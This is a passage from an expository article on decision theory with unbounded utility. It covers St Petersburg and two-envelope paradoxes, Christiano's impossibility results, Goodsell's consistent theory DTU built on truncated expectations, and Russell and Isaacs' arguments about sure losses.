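The new argument uses a second, separate coin, also tossed repeatedly. The *New* prospect is an ordinary St Petersburg prospect on this coin. Let Mₙ be the event that one of the two coins first lands tails on toss n and the other first lands tails on toss n or earlier. Unless a coin lands heads forever, exactly one of M₁, M₂, M₃, … occurs.

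Given Mₙ, neither First-Toss nor New can pay more than 2ⁿ, so both are simple. They also have the same chances of paying each amount, because Mₙ treats the two coins alike. M₂, for instance, covers three cases:

- The original coin takes one toss and the new coin takes two (chance 1/8). First-Toss pays 2 and New pays 4.
- The original coin takes two tosses and the new coin takes one (chance 1/8). First-Toss pays 4 and New pays 2.
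- Both coins take two tosses (chance 1/16). Both prospects pay 4.

So each prospect has a 1/8 chance of yielding 2 and a 3/16 chance of yielding 4. By the restricted form of stochastic equivalence, they are equally good given M₂, and likewise given every other Mₙ. The countable sure-thing principle then implies that First-Toss and New are equally good overall. Repeating the argument while ignoring the original coin's first toss shows that Second-Toss and New are equally good too. By transitivity, First-Toss and Second-Toss are equally good, which contradicts the fact that First-Toss is strictly better.

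So people who blame totality or stochastic equivalence for the contradiction would have to reject these principles for simple prospects as well as infinite ones, even though the principles are much harder to doubt in simple cases. For instance, winning £10 on heads would no longer have to be as good as winning £10 on tails. Goodsell concludes that the conflict is really between unbounded utility and the countable sure-thing principle.

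### The two-envelope puzzle

The contradiction grew out of a recreational puzzle. In 1942 the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two people who each claim to have the finer necktie. A judge decides, and the winner must give their tie to the loser. Each person reasons that the bet favours them, because they might lose their own tie but might also win a better one. The economist Barry Nalebuff recounted this history in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, a 1989 column about a version of the puzzle with money.

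In that version, two people each get an envelope, and one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. If one person finds $10, the other envelope seems equally likely to contain $5 or $20, which averages $12.50, so it seems better to switch. But the other person can reason in the same way, and they can't both gain by switching.

This version wrongly treats half and double as equally likely whatever amount is in the envelope. That would require infinitely many amounts to be equally likely, which no probability distribution allows. The argument also fails if nobody opens an envelope and x stands for the amount in one's own. Ackermans (2025) explains in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* that this confuses the actual amount with the expected amount. If the envelopes are known to contain $50 and $100, each has an expected value of $75, which is not the amount in either.

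But the odds don't need to be even. Someone who finds an amount Y is indifferent to switching if they think Y is twice as likely to be the larger amount as the smaller, since 2/3 × Y/2 + 1/3 × 2Y = Y. If the odds are any better, they should switch. Nalebuff showed that both people could want to switch whatever they found, provided that the expected utility of an envelope is infinite. If it were finite, both envelopes would have the same expected utility before anyone opened them, so switching couldn't bring an expected gain in every case. Nalebuff dismissed infinite expected utility as a "monstrous hypothesis", a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician J. E. Littlewood.

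Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, described probability distributions that bring the puzzle back, and connected it with the St Petersburg paradox. In one of them, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on. Each possible amount is twice the one before and two thirds as likely. Someone who finds $1 knows that the other envelope contains $2. Someone who finds any larger amount x has a 2/5 chance of doubling it by switching and a 3/5 chance of halving it, so the other envelope has an expected value of

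2/5 × 2x + 3/5 × x/2 = 11x/10.

Switching is therefore better whatever the person finds, even though they cannot tell the envelopes apart before opening one. Broome thought nobody had yet solved the puzzle satisfactorily, but he suggested accepting that such gambles are possible and rejecting the step from "better whatever I find" to "better". *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (Arntzenius and McCarthy 1997) takes the same position.

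Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, simplified the problem further by filling each envelope with the result of its own St Petersburg game. Any amount in envelope A is finite, so someone who sees it would rather have B, which still has infinite expected value. Chalmers inferred that reasoning of this kind is invalid in general. He explained that the expected gain from switching is an infinite sum whose gains and losses both diverge. Grouping its terms by the amount in A makes every group positive, and grouping them by the amount in B makes every group negative. The Pasadena game's sum depends on the order of its terms for a similar reason.

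Russell and Isaacs use the same two games to show that the countable sure-thing principle makes each game better than the other. Given any result of game A, B is better, so the principle ranks B above A. The same reasoning applied to the results of game B ranks A above B. This argument does not assume that the two games are equally good. Unlike Chalmers, Russell and Isaacs respond by keeping the principle.

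Dietrich and List (2005) make the fullest case against the principle, which they call event-wise dominance, in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*. They derive indifference between the unopened envelopes from stochastic equivalence, without calculating any infinite expectation. They think event-wise dominance is appealing because it resembles statewise dominance, which is much safer. In Broome's example, if you find $2, the other envelope contains either $1 or $4. Switching is better given the $2, but worse in the state where the other envelope contains $1. An option can therefore be better given every event without being better in every state, and only the latter is dominance in the ordinary sense.

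This explains how the two principles differ, but it doesn't show that the countable sure-thing principle is false, because the finite sure-thing principle also groups together states in which different options do better. Dietrich and List add an example with bounded prizes. Each envelope contains a fraction of a dollar strictly between 0 and 1, and every pair of fractions is possible. After looking, people who judge gambles only by their best possible result will always want to switch, because the other envelope could contain more, while people who judge only by the worst possible result will always want to keep what they have. Both groups are indifferent before looking. The example gives someone who maximises expected utility no reason to reject the countable principle, since maximising expected utility never conflicts with that principle when utility is bounded.

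Ackermans distinguishes five versions of the argument for switching when the expected amounts are infinite, and concludes that one contains a formal mistake and the other four depend on a questionable decision rule.

### Christiano's impossibility results

If a prospect is described only by its probabilities, we can derive a contradiction in even fewer steps. Russell and Isaacs observe that the St Petersburg prospect is a mixture of its own prizes, with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same chances. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so an infinite version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence principle implies that the prospect is better than itself.

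Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proves related results from very few assumptions. He does not assume totality or a utility function. His simplest theorem doesn't need transitivity either. It shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

- *Antisymmetry*: no two lotteries are each worse than the other.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and a series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the last. So X₁ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, X₂ is worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₄, and so on. X₀ is also worse than a coin toss between X₀ and X₁.
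- *Dominance*: if each lottery in an infinite list is worse than its counterpart in another list, then mixing the first list is worse than mixing the second with the same probabilities.

The proof writes one lottery in two ways:

1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

= 1/2 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁) + 1/4 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂) + 1/8 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄) + …

Both lines give X₀ a total probability of 1/2, X₁ a probability of 1/4, and so on. But each term in the top line is worse than the matching term in the bottom line, so by dominance the lottery is worse than itself. The two lines count as the same lottery only because Christiano describes lotteries by their probabilities, which assumes stochastic equivalence. Those who reject stochastic equivalence can therefore resist this proof, but not the argument from two separate St Petersburg games.

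His stronger theorem applies when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It replaces dominance with a weaker condition, under which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for "worse". Suppose a gamble pays 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The contradiction comes from grouping the prizes in two ways:

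- Pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. The first prize in each pair is twice as likely as the second, so the pairs are worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3, then 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × (−27) = −3, and so on. Every part is worse than 0, so the gamble is worse than 0.
- Set the 1 aside and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. These pairs are worth 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1, then 2/3 × (−27) + 1/3 × 81 = 9, and so on. Every part is better than 0, so the gamble is better than 0.

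Christiano later added a version in which each prize is exactly twice as important as the last and has the opposite sign, so each pair of consecutive prizes is worth 0. Instead of dominance, he assumes that a mixture of lotteries that are each as good as some outcome is also as good as that outcome. He also assumes transitivity, and that a coin toss between a better and a worse lottery falls strictly between them. Pairing the prizes from the start makes the gamble worth 0. But setting aside the first prize, which has utility 1, and pairing the rest leaves a half chance of utility 1 and otherwise something worth 0, which is better than 0.

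Christiano thinks the easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to reject unbounded utility. But he points out that whether utility is unbounded depends on what someone prefers, so people may not be free to reject it. If they are committed to it, he thinks they should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, or at least stop ranking lotteries. They could still have preferences between uncertain states of affairs, but would need "a totally different kind of machinery" to analyse them, which he doesn't specify.

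Several commenters replied that the theorems assume preferences over every probability distribution. Unbounded utility causes no trouble if extreme outcomes are always sufficiently unlikely, or if each lottery has only finitely many outcomes. Christiano answered that his own uncertainty about how many happy people there will be already seems to have no finite expectation. He also doubted that restricting each decision to finitely many outcomes would work. If a child may face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' choices about how to raise the child have infinitely many possible outcomes.

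Giving up probabilities seems drastic when we can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the principles about infinite mixtures instead. Christiano wrote in his later addition that he had become more sympathetic to this option, and Goodsell takes it in the theory DTU.

### What each response gives up

Anyone who keeps unbounded utility, St Petersburg prospects and expected utility for simple prospects has to give up the countable sure-thing principle, whatever they think about totality or stochastic equivalence. Those who also reject totality or stochastic equivalence generally have further reasons. For example, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject stochastic equivalence because it conflicts with a principle about adding and subtracting gambles. The countable sure-thing principle implies versions of the finite sure-thing principle and statewise dominance, so anyone who rejects either of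 these has to reject the countable principle too.

| What the response gives up | Who defends or explores it | Can the countable sure-thing principle stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility | Savage; Nalebuff; Russell and Isaacs | Yes |
| Prospect richness, so that no single gamble has unbounded prizes | Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Jeffrey; Hong | Yes |
| The countable sure-thing principle | Arntzenius and McCarthy; Chalmers; Dietrich and List; Goodsell | No |
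| Totality | Colyvan; Easwaran; Lauwers; Meacham | No |
| Stochastic equivalence | Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane; Lauwers and Vallentyne | No |
| The sure-thing principle | Buchak; Nicholas Smith | No |
| Statewise dominance | Fine; Nicholas Smith | No |
| Ranking gambles by probabilities at all | Christiano, for those committed to unbounded utility | It no longer applies |

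## Keeping the finite principles and dropping the countable one

Goodsell responds to the contradiction by dropping the countable sure-thing principle and keeping the other six assumptions. This works only if those six are consistent with each other. Other philosophers had given up totality, dominance or stochastic equivalence to allow unbounded utility, and it was unclear whether a theory could keep all three. In *Decision theory unbound*, published in *Noûs*, Goodsell proves that one can.

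The countable principle expresses the tempting thought that if you would prefer one prospect to another whatever you were about to learn, you should prefer it already. Goodsell does not claim that the principle is easy to give up, and Russell and Isaacs think that people who violate it show much the same failings as people who depart from expected utility theory in everyday cases. Goodsell leaves open whether unbounded utility or the countable principle is true, and asks what decision theory looks like if utility is unbounded.

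### The axioms of DTU

Goodsell calls the resulting theory DTU, for "decision theory with unbounded utility". Four of its seven axioms come from Savage: preordering, totality, prospect richness and the sure-thing principle. The others are unbounded utility, stochastic dominance and *Archimedean outcomes*, the assumption that every outcome has a utility. This last one excludes outcomes that are infinitely good or bad, and outcomes that differ only infinitesimally.

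DTU's version of stochastic dominance adds that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. This implies stochastic equivalence, so no separate axiom is needed for it. If two prospects give the same probabilities to the same utilities, each is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given level, so they are equally good.

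A weaker theory, DU, requires totality only for simple prospects whose outcomes can all be ranked against each other. DU is useful because its consistency proof needs only elementary mathematics, and the proof for DTU adds one step to it.

### Consequences of the axioms

Statewise dominance is not an axiom of DTU, but it follows from stochastic dominance. Suppose X is certain to turn out at least as well as Y. Then X exceeds any level of utility that Y exceeds, so X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given level. If X also has some chance of turning out better than Y, then for some level, there is a chance that X exceeds it and Y does not. X is more likely than Y to exceed that level, so X is better by stochastic dominance.

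Since prospects with the same probabilities are equally good, we can also ignore states and rank probability distributions over utilities. Savage's sure-thing principle then becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence principle. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin that is independent of whatever determines X, Y and Z, and that X on heads and Z on tails is at least as good as Y on heads and Z on tails. By the sure-thing principle, this ranking doesn't depend on Z, because the two gambles agree on tails. Replacing Z with X shows that X is at least as good as a coin toss between X and Y, and replacing Z with Y shows that such a toss is at least as good as Y. By transitivity, X ≿ Y. If the first gamble had been worse than the second, the same steps would have made X worse than Y.

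Finally, DTU implies that simple prospects are ranked by their expected utilities. Goodsell shows this by slightly varying von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The theory thus explains why ordinary expected utility calculations work, without assuming that they do.

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell restates DTU directly in terms of probability distributions. The restated theory has four axioms: total preordering, independence, expected utility for simple prospects, and stochastic dominance. Proving the theory consistent requires finding a ranking that satisfies all four.

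### Truncated expectations

A set of axioms is consistent if some ranking satisfies all of them. If every prospect had an expected utility, ranking prospects by expected utility would satisfy them. Goodsell's proof replaces the expected utility of a prospect with a series of numbers that exist for every prospect.

Given a positive number t, we can alter a prospect X by replacing every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t, leaving the probabilities as they are. The expected utility of the altered prospect is the *truncated expectation* of X, written here as Vₜ(X). It is always finite, because all the altered utilities lie between −t and t.

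Truncating the St Petersburg prospect at t = 1,024 leaves the first ten prizes unchanged, and each contributes 1 to the expectation. It reduces all later prizes to 1,024. Their total probability is 1/1,024, so together they add 1, and the truncated expectation is 11.

The nth prize in the sweetened version is 2ⁿ + 1. The first nine prizes are unchanged and contribute 9 + (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512), or about 9.998. The tenth prize is 1,025, so it and all later prizes become 1,024. Together they have a probability of 1/512 and contribute 2, so the total is about 11.998.

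| t | St Petersburg | Sweetened St Petersburg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 5.875 | 0.875 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 11.998 | 0.998 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 21.999998 | 0.999998 |

Both columns grow without limit, but the sweetened prospect stays ahead, and its lead approaches the one unit by which its prizes are larger.

The excess probability has to move to t, not disappear. A footnote in Goodsell's dissertation gives a formula that leaves it out. At t = 1,024, that formula would give the St Petersburg prospect 10 and the sweetened version only 9.998, because it would count the prize of 1,024 but not the prize of 1,025. A ranking based on that formula would violate dominance, so the proof needs the definition in Goodsell's main text, which is used here.

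In the ranking for DU, X ranks at least as high as Y if, beyond some point, the truncated expectation of X is at least as great as that of Y. That is, there is a number s such that Vₜ(X) ≥ Vₜ(Y) for every t > s.

### Checking the ranking

The ranking is a preordering, since every prospect ranks at least as high as itself and the ranking is transitive. For example, if X does at least as well as Y for every t beyond 100, and Y does at least as well as Z for every t beyond 500, then X does at least as well as Z for every t beyond 500.

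*Simple expected utility.* A simple prospect has finitely many possible utilities, so their absolute values have a maximum. Once t exceeds that maximum, truncation changes nothing, so the truncated expectation equals the ordinary expected utility. Simple prospects therefore rank by expected utility. In particular, a 1/x chance of utility x is as good as a certain utility of 1, as the definition of utility requires.

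*Independence.* Truncation alters the utilities in a mixture but not its proportions. So the truncated expectation of a mixture is the mixture of the truncated expectations:

Vₜ(pX + (1 − p)Z) = pVₜ(X) + (1 − p)Vₜ(Z).

When we compare pX + (1 − p)Z with pY + (1 − p)Z, the term for Z cancels, leaving pVₜ(X) and pVₜ(Y), which rank the same way as Vₜ(X) and Vₜ(Y). For example, at t = 1,024 a St Petersburg ticket has a truncated expectation of 11, and a coin toss between the ticket and nothing has one of 5.5, so the coin toss ranks below the ticket. The two would tie if both had the value infinity.

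*Stochastic dominance.* The truncated expectation of X can also be written as

Vₜ(X) = −t + the area under the graph of P(u(X) > s), for s from −t to t.

The difference between Vₜ(X) and Vₜ(Y) is therefore the area between the two graphs. If X is at least as likely as Y to exceed each level, its graph never falls below Y's, so Vₜ(X) is at least Vₜ(Y) for every t. If X is also more likely than Y to exceed some level, it is more likely to exceed every level slightly above that one. The area between the graphs then becomes positive, and increasing t further never reduces it.

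The two St Petersburg prospects illustrate this. The sweetened version is certain to exceed any level from 2 up to 3, while the plain one has only a 1/2 chance of doing so, so this stretch adds 1/2 to the sweetened version's lead. The stretch from 4 to 5 adds 1/4, the stretch from 8 to 9 adds 1/8, and so on, which gives the differences in the table.

The remaining axioms hold because the ranking covers every distribution over the real numbers and depends only on the distribution, so DU is consistent.

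### How the countable principle fails

This ranking must violate the countable sure-thing principle, since otherwise the contradiction would return. The First-Toss and Second-Toss prospects are a counterexample to the principle. Let Eₙ be the event that the coin takes n tosses to land tails, counting from the second toss. First-Toss is better by one unit given each Eₙ, but the two prospects have the same distribution, so they tie at every t.

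The table divides their truncated expectations at t = 1,024 between the events, weighting each event by its probability.

| Events | Contribution to First-Toss | Contribution to Second-Toss | Lead of First-Toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ to E₉ | 9.998 | 9 | +0.998 |
| E₁₀ and all later events | 1.002 | 2 | −0.998 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Truncation affects neither prospect on the first nine events, where First-Toss is ahead. On the later events, truncation reduces the larger prizes on which First-Toss's advantage depends, which puts First-Toss behind by exactly as much as it is ahead on the first nine.

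First-Toss leads on each event once t is large enough, but at every value of t it still trails on infinitely many events. The countable principle allows a conclusion about the whole prospect to be drawn from the first of these facts, and that inference fails in this ranking.

### From a partial ranking to a total one

The ranking so far leaves some prospects uncompared. The alternating St Petersburg prospect, which pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, has a truncated expectation of −1/3 at t = 1,024, −2/3 at t = 2,048, −1/3 again at t = 4,096, and so on. It ranks above a sure utility of −0.7 and below a sure utility of −0.3. But it does not rank above, below or level with a sure utility of −1/2, because its truncated expectation keeps moving above and below −1/2 however large t gets.

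To obtain the full theory DTU, Goodsell uses a mathematical device called a *non-principal ultrafilter*, which sorts all sets of truncation levels into large ones and small ones. The sorting has to obey four rules:

- Of any set of levels and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The levels that two large sets have in common also form a large set.
- No bounded set is large.

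X now ranks at least as high as Y if the levels at which Vₜ(X) ≥ Vₜ(Y) form a large set. The ranking is total because either these levels form a large set or the levels at which Vₜ(Y) > Vₜ(X) do. It is transitive because if Vₜ(X) ≥ Vₜ(Y) on one large set and Vₜ(Y) ≥ Vₜ(Z) on another, then Vₜ(X) ≥ Vₜ(Z) on their overlap, which is large by the third rule. Independence holds because its algebra works separately at each level. Simple expected utility and stochastic dominance hold because, by the earlier arguments, the required comparisons hold at every level beyond some point, and these levels form a large set since those left out are bounded.

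The word "non-principal" refers to the last rule. Without it, one could call a set large whenever it contains the level 1,024. That would satisfy the first three rules, but it would truncate everything at 1,024, making a prize of 2,048 no better than a prize of 1,024. The last rule ensures that no single level or bounded range of levels determines the ranking.

Mathematicians can use a form of the axiom of choice to prove that a suitable sorting exists, but the proof doesn't determine which sets are large, and this can affect how prospects rank. For example, the alternating prospect is better than a sure utility of −1/2 under some ultrafilters, worse under others, and equally good under others. The axioms of DTU allow all three rankings.

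Goodsell credits this strategy to Luc Lauwers, who used it in *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (2016). Lauwers noticed that the ranking by truncated expectations satisfies preordering and independence, and that an ultrafilter can make it total. His result covered weaker sets of axioms than DU and DTU. Goodsell found the strategy independently and extended the result to DU and DTU themselves.

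Lauwers and several others doubt that such prospects can all be ranked, but the consistency of the total theory matters to them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists think rational preferences must at least be coherently extendible. People may leave some options unranked, but it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other requirement of rationality. If DU were consistent and DTU were not, nobody with unbounded utilities who met the requirements of DU could do this, but the ultrafilter shows that it can be done.

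### Dietrich and List's axioms

Dietrich and List had proposed a similar solution for the two-envelope puzzle in 2004, but with fewer principles. They start from the *indifference principle*, which is stochastic equivalence applied to lotteries over money. They argue that a payoff, properly described, includes everything the chooser cares about, so the chooser can strictly prefer one lottery to another only if the two give at least one payoff different probabilities.

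They trace the principle to a more basic one, which they call independence of non-payoff characteristics. It says that replacing each of two lotteries with one that has the same distribution never changes the preference between them. The two principles are equivalent, given transitivity and the trivial claim that every lottery is at least as good as itself. If each lottery is exactly as good as its replacement, then by transitivity the preference between the originals also holds between the replacements. Conversely, if L₁ and L₂ have the same distribution, L₁ must compare with L₂ just as it compares with itself, so the two are equally good.

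In Broome's version of the puzzle, each amount is as likely to be in one envelope as in the other. For example, the chance of finding $2 is 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18 for both. So, by the indifference principle, the unopened envelopes are equally good. Dietrich and List avoid the shorter argument that the envelopes are equally good because both have infinite expected value, since the same reasoning would imply that an extra dollar in every state is worthless.

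They combine the indifference principle with *finite expectation maximisation*, under which people rank lotteries by expected value when those values are finite. The two principles together imply the preference for switching after seeing any amount. They also suggest keeping statewise dominance, which supports taking the extra dollar, but they reject event-wise dominance, their version of the countable principle.

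These principles are much weaker than DTU. They do not include totality or the sure-thing principle, and the indifference principle is compatible with any attitude to risk. Dietrich and List state that no contradiction remains once event-wise dominance is dropped, but their preprint constructs no ranking that satisfies the remaining principles. A variant of Goodsell's ranking does satisfy them. It treats two prospects as equally good if the difference between their truncated expectations shrinks to zero, so it agrees with expected utility wherever that is finite. It still satisfies stochastic dominance, because a dominating prospect's lead in truncated expectation never shrinks.

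### Which kinds of dominance survive

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make a stronger claim about dominance in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from God's garden. She wants above all to stay and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible.

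If Eve takes only finitely many other pieces, she can also take piece 1 and stay in the garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, so she is better off with the extra piece. Taking piece 1 is therefore better whatever else she does, and the same goes for every other piece. But if she takes them all, she has to leave, which is far worse than taking none.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that "in infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options." They contrast Eve with someone choosing clothes for a party. If green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, socks and shirt, and there are only finitely many outfits, then the best outfit must include the green trousers. Eve has no best option for piece 1 to belong to, because she can improve on any finite number of pieces by taking one more.

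Goodsell notes that their conclusion could be read as rejecting even statewise dominance. That would be an overreaction, because DTU keeps statewise dominance and is consistent. But the apple example supports a narrower reading. In that example, a "dominant option" is the better choice about one piece, with the choices about all the other pieces held fixed. Statewise dominance compares complete options, and it does not recommend taking every piece.

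Arntzenius and colleagues apply the same idea to an infinite package of bets. Each bet looks favourable, but the whole package is certain to lose a dollar. They judge that accepting the whole package is worse than accepting none of it, as statewise dominance implies.

| Form of reasoning | X is better than Y if it does at least as well, and sometimes better, on | Status in DTU |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | Every state | Kept |
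| Stochastic dominance | The chance of exceeding each level of utility | Kept |
| Repeated use of the sure-thing principle | Each of finitely many events | Kept |
| Countable sure-thing principle | Each of infinitely many events | Rejected |

The table omits piece-by-piece reasoning about infinitely many choices because such reasoning is a rule for building an option rather than for comparing two options. DTU gives it no support, and the package of bets is a counterexample to it.

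### What the axioms leave undecided

The consistency proof shows that no contradiction follows from DTU, provided the mathematics used in the proof is consistent. So the paradoxes in the previous section don't force anyone who accepts unbounded utility to give up dominance, stochastic equivalence or totality. There may be other reasons to give them up, such as a conflict with some attractive principle that DTU leaves out.

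However, consistency is not evidence that the axioms are true. The classical theory, with bounded utility and the countable principle, is also consistent, so a consistency proof can't decide between the two theories. The proof also doesn't show that truncated expectations are the right measure of a prospect's value. It uses them only to show that some ranking satisfies the axioms, and other rankings satisfy the same axioms but disagree about particular gambles. DTU doesn't even settle whether every prospect with a finite expected utility is exactly as good as getting that utility for certain.

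The symmetrical St Petersburg prospect, which splits each chance of 1/2ⁿ equally between a gain and a loss of 2ⁿ, shows how wide the disagreement can be. If we truncate gains at t and losses at −t, the two sides cancel and the prospect is worth 0. But Goodsell points out that the proof also works if the two limits differ, as long as both grow without bound. Suppose we truncate gains at 4,096 and losses at −1,024. The gains then contribute 6.5 and the losses −5.5, so the truncated expectation is 1. It stays at 1 if we keep the upper limit four times as far from zero as the lower one. If the upper limit is instead the square of the lower one, the truncated expectation grows without bound, and the prospect is better than every outcome.

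Depending on the limits chosen, the symmetrical prospect can be equal in value to any outcome, or better or worse than all of them. All these valuations are compatible with DTU, but only the value 0 fits the idea that swapping all gains and losses should reverse a ranking.

DTU does rule out some valuations that weaker theories allow. In 2008 Terrence Fine showed that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with a standard set of axioms for preferences. Hájek and Nover objected that one could then value Pasadena above the other two. Under DTU, Pasadena must rank below both when the same coin determines all three games, because Altadena always pays one unit more than Pasadena, and St Petersburg pays the same as Pasadena if the coin lands tails on the first toss and more in every other case.

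## Sure losses and refused information

Russell and Isaacs argue that people who violate the countable sure-thing principle will make choices that are certain to leave them worse off, and will pay to avoid useful information. They mainly criticize people who keep Savage's finite sure-thing principle but drop the countable one, as Goodsell does in DTU. They think the best reasons for the finite principle also support the countable one. If so, people should either accept both principles, which means giving up unbounded utility, or reject both.

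### Lin and the two tickets

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, ranks simple gambles by their expected value and respects dominance. She owns ticket A, for a St Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and ticket B, for the same kind of game played with a separate coin, in exchange for ticket A. The ride there and back costs $50, so the exchange would leave Lin with ticket B and an extra $50. Since the tickets are equally good, she sets off.

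On the stranger's porch, Lin reads on her phone that ticket B has won $16. Trading would now get her only $116, and ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with the ticket she started with, having lost $50.

She would have done the same if ticket B had won a billion dollars. Anyone who knew her preferences could have predicted that she would go, refuse to trade and lose the fare. Staying at home would have left her $50 better off however the coins fell.

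This would not happen if the games had a limit. If each game stopped after 1,000 tosses and paid nothing if tails had not come up, each ticket would be worth $1,000. Lin would still usually refuse to trade, but she would accept if ticket B had won $1,024 or more, and that chance would make the trip worth about $939 to her. In the unlimited game, no result is good enough to make her trade.

Rejecting stochastic equivalence does not solve Lin's problem. Suppose she denies that the tickets are equally good and does not prefer B plus $50 to A. By totality, A is then at least as good as B plus $50, which is better than B. So she prefers A plus $50 to B, and the same argument applies with the tickets exchanged.

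### Paying not to know

If Lin predicts that she will refuse to trade, she can avoid this loss by staying at home. But this kind of planning causes a different loss in a second story.

This time, the stranger will visit Lin and tell her what ticket A has won. She can then keep her winnings or pay $100 to exchange them for ticket B, whose result is still unknown. She can also pay $50 in advance to avoid the meeting.

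Lin knows she will trade, because any amount ticket A has won will be finite. Meeting the stranger therefore amounts to exchanging A for B minus $100. She currently prefers A minus $50 to that, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Yet she could have met the stranger, listened and kept ticket A for free.

| Story | Strategy | What Lin ends up with | Does she choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip to Long Beach | Stay at home | A | No |
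| | Go and trade | B + $50 | She plans to |
| | Go and keep A | A − $50 | Yes, after learning B's result |
| Visit from the stranger | Pay to avoid the meeting | A − $50 | Yes |
| | Meet and keep A | A | No |
| | Meet and trade | B − $100 | She foresees that she would |

In both stories Lin ends up with A minus $50 when she could have had A.

### Why the number of answers may not matter

Savage illustrated the finite sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy even without knowing who will win. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) extends this reasoning to questions with infinitely many answers.

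If the businessman preferred not to buy until he heard the result, he would be in Lin's position. He would know that hearing it would make him buy, whoever won, and he might pay to avoid hearing it. Russell and Isaacs give three reasons to avoid such preferences:

- *Dominated strategies.* New information should not lead people into a strategy that was certain to turn out worse than another one they could have followed. Under ideal conditions, people who satisfy the finite principle never do this, and anyone who violates it will do it in some situation.
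- *The value of information.* In 1966 I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected utility never expect to lose by getting free information before they choose. Lin would rather commit herself to the exchange in Long Beach than let ticket B's result guide her.
- *Expert advice.* Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and values learns something that he may not reveal, but he can still give advice. Arntzenius argued in 2008 that people should follow such advice. A friend who had seen ticket B's result would tell Lin not to trade, whatever the result was. She knows this in advance and still prefers the trade.

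These reasons involve some idealisation, such as assuming that people can tell exactly what they have learned. But the reasons do not depend on how many things people might learn. Russell and Isaacs also point out that questions with infinitely many possible answers are quite ordinary, since there is no finite list of everything someone might see looking out of a window.

Other arguments for the finite principle may not support the countable one. Russell and Isaacs are less sure about arguments from long-run results and from sets of bets accepted all at once. Someone who accepts the finite principle only for those reasons could consistently reject the countable one.

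Reasons that apply in both the finite and the countable case need not be decisive in both, because only the countable principle is incompatible with unbounded utility. A defender of DTU can therefore accept that Lin's losses count against DTU but think that a limit on the value of happy lives would be worse.

### Whether a rational person can lose

Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think that rationality applies only to what someone does at a particular time. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the porch are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs reply that this would also excuse people who violate the finite principle. They add that their argument doesn't need rules about how choices at different times should fit together, because it can be about the strategies a person endorses at one time.

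Russell gives an argument of this kind that compares three options. A person can take something, leave it, or follow the rule of taking it only if the answer to some question makes taking it at least as good as leaving it. The rule uses more information, so following it should be at least as good as leaving the thing. If taking it is at least as good as leaving it given every possible answer, following the rule amounts to taking it. Taking it must therefore be at least as good as leaving it even before anyone knows the answer.

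In Lin's case, the question is what ticket B has won. Given any answer, keeping ticket A is better than having B plus $50, so the rule tells her to keep A. Yet before she learns the answer, she prefers B plus $50. A defender of DTU has to say that doing whatever further information supports can be a worse policy than ignoring the information. This seems harder to accept than the claim that people sometimes do badly because they change their minds.

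Lin could also use *resolute choice*, settling on a strategy and sticking to it even when it no longer looks best. She would then hand over ticket A for $116 in Long Beach. Russell and Isaacs regard resolute choice as giving up, because decision theory would guide only her initial choice of strategy. Resolute choice would also keep people who violate the finite principle from choosing dominated strategies, so it weakens the argument from dominated strategies for both principles.

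Arntzenius and colleagues defend people who cannot bind themselves in this way. They imagine two lottery tickets, A and B, each worth some power of two in dollars. If one is worth more than $1, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, so its expected value is 8/7 of the first ticket's value. A player learns that A is worth, say, $4, and can pay one cent to receive B's value minus A's. The organisers then erase the player's memory of A's value and reveal B's. The player can pay another cent to receive A's value minus B's.

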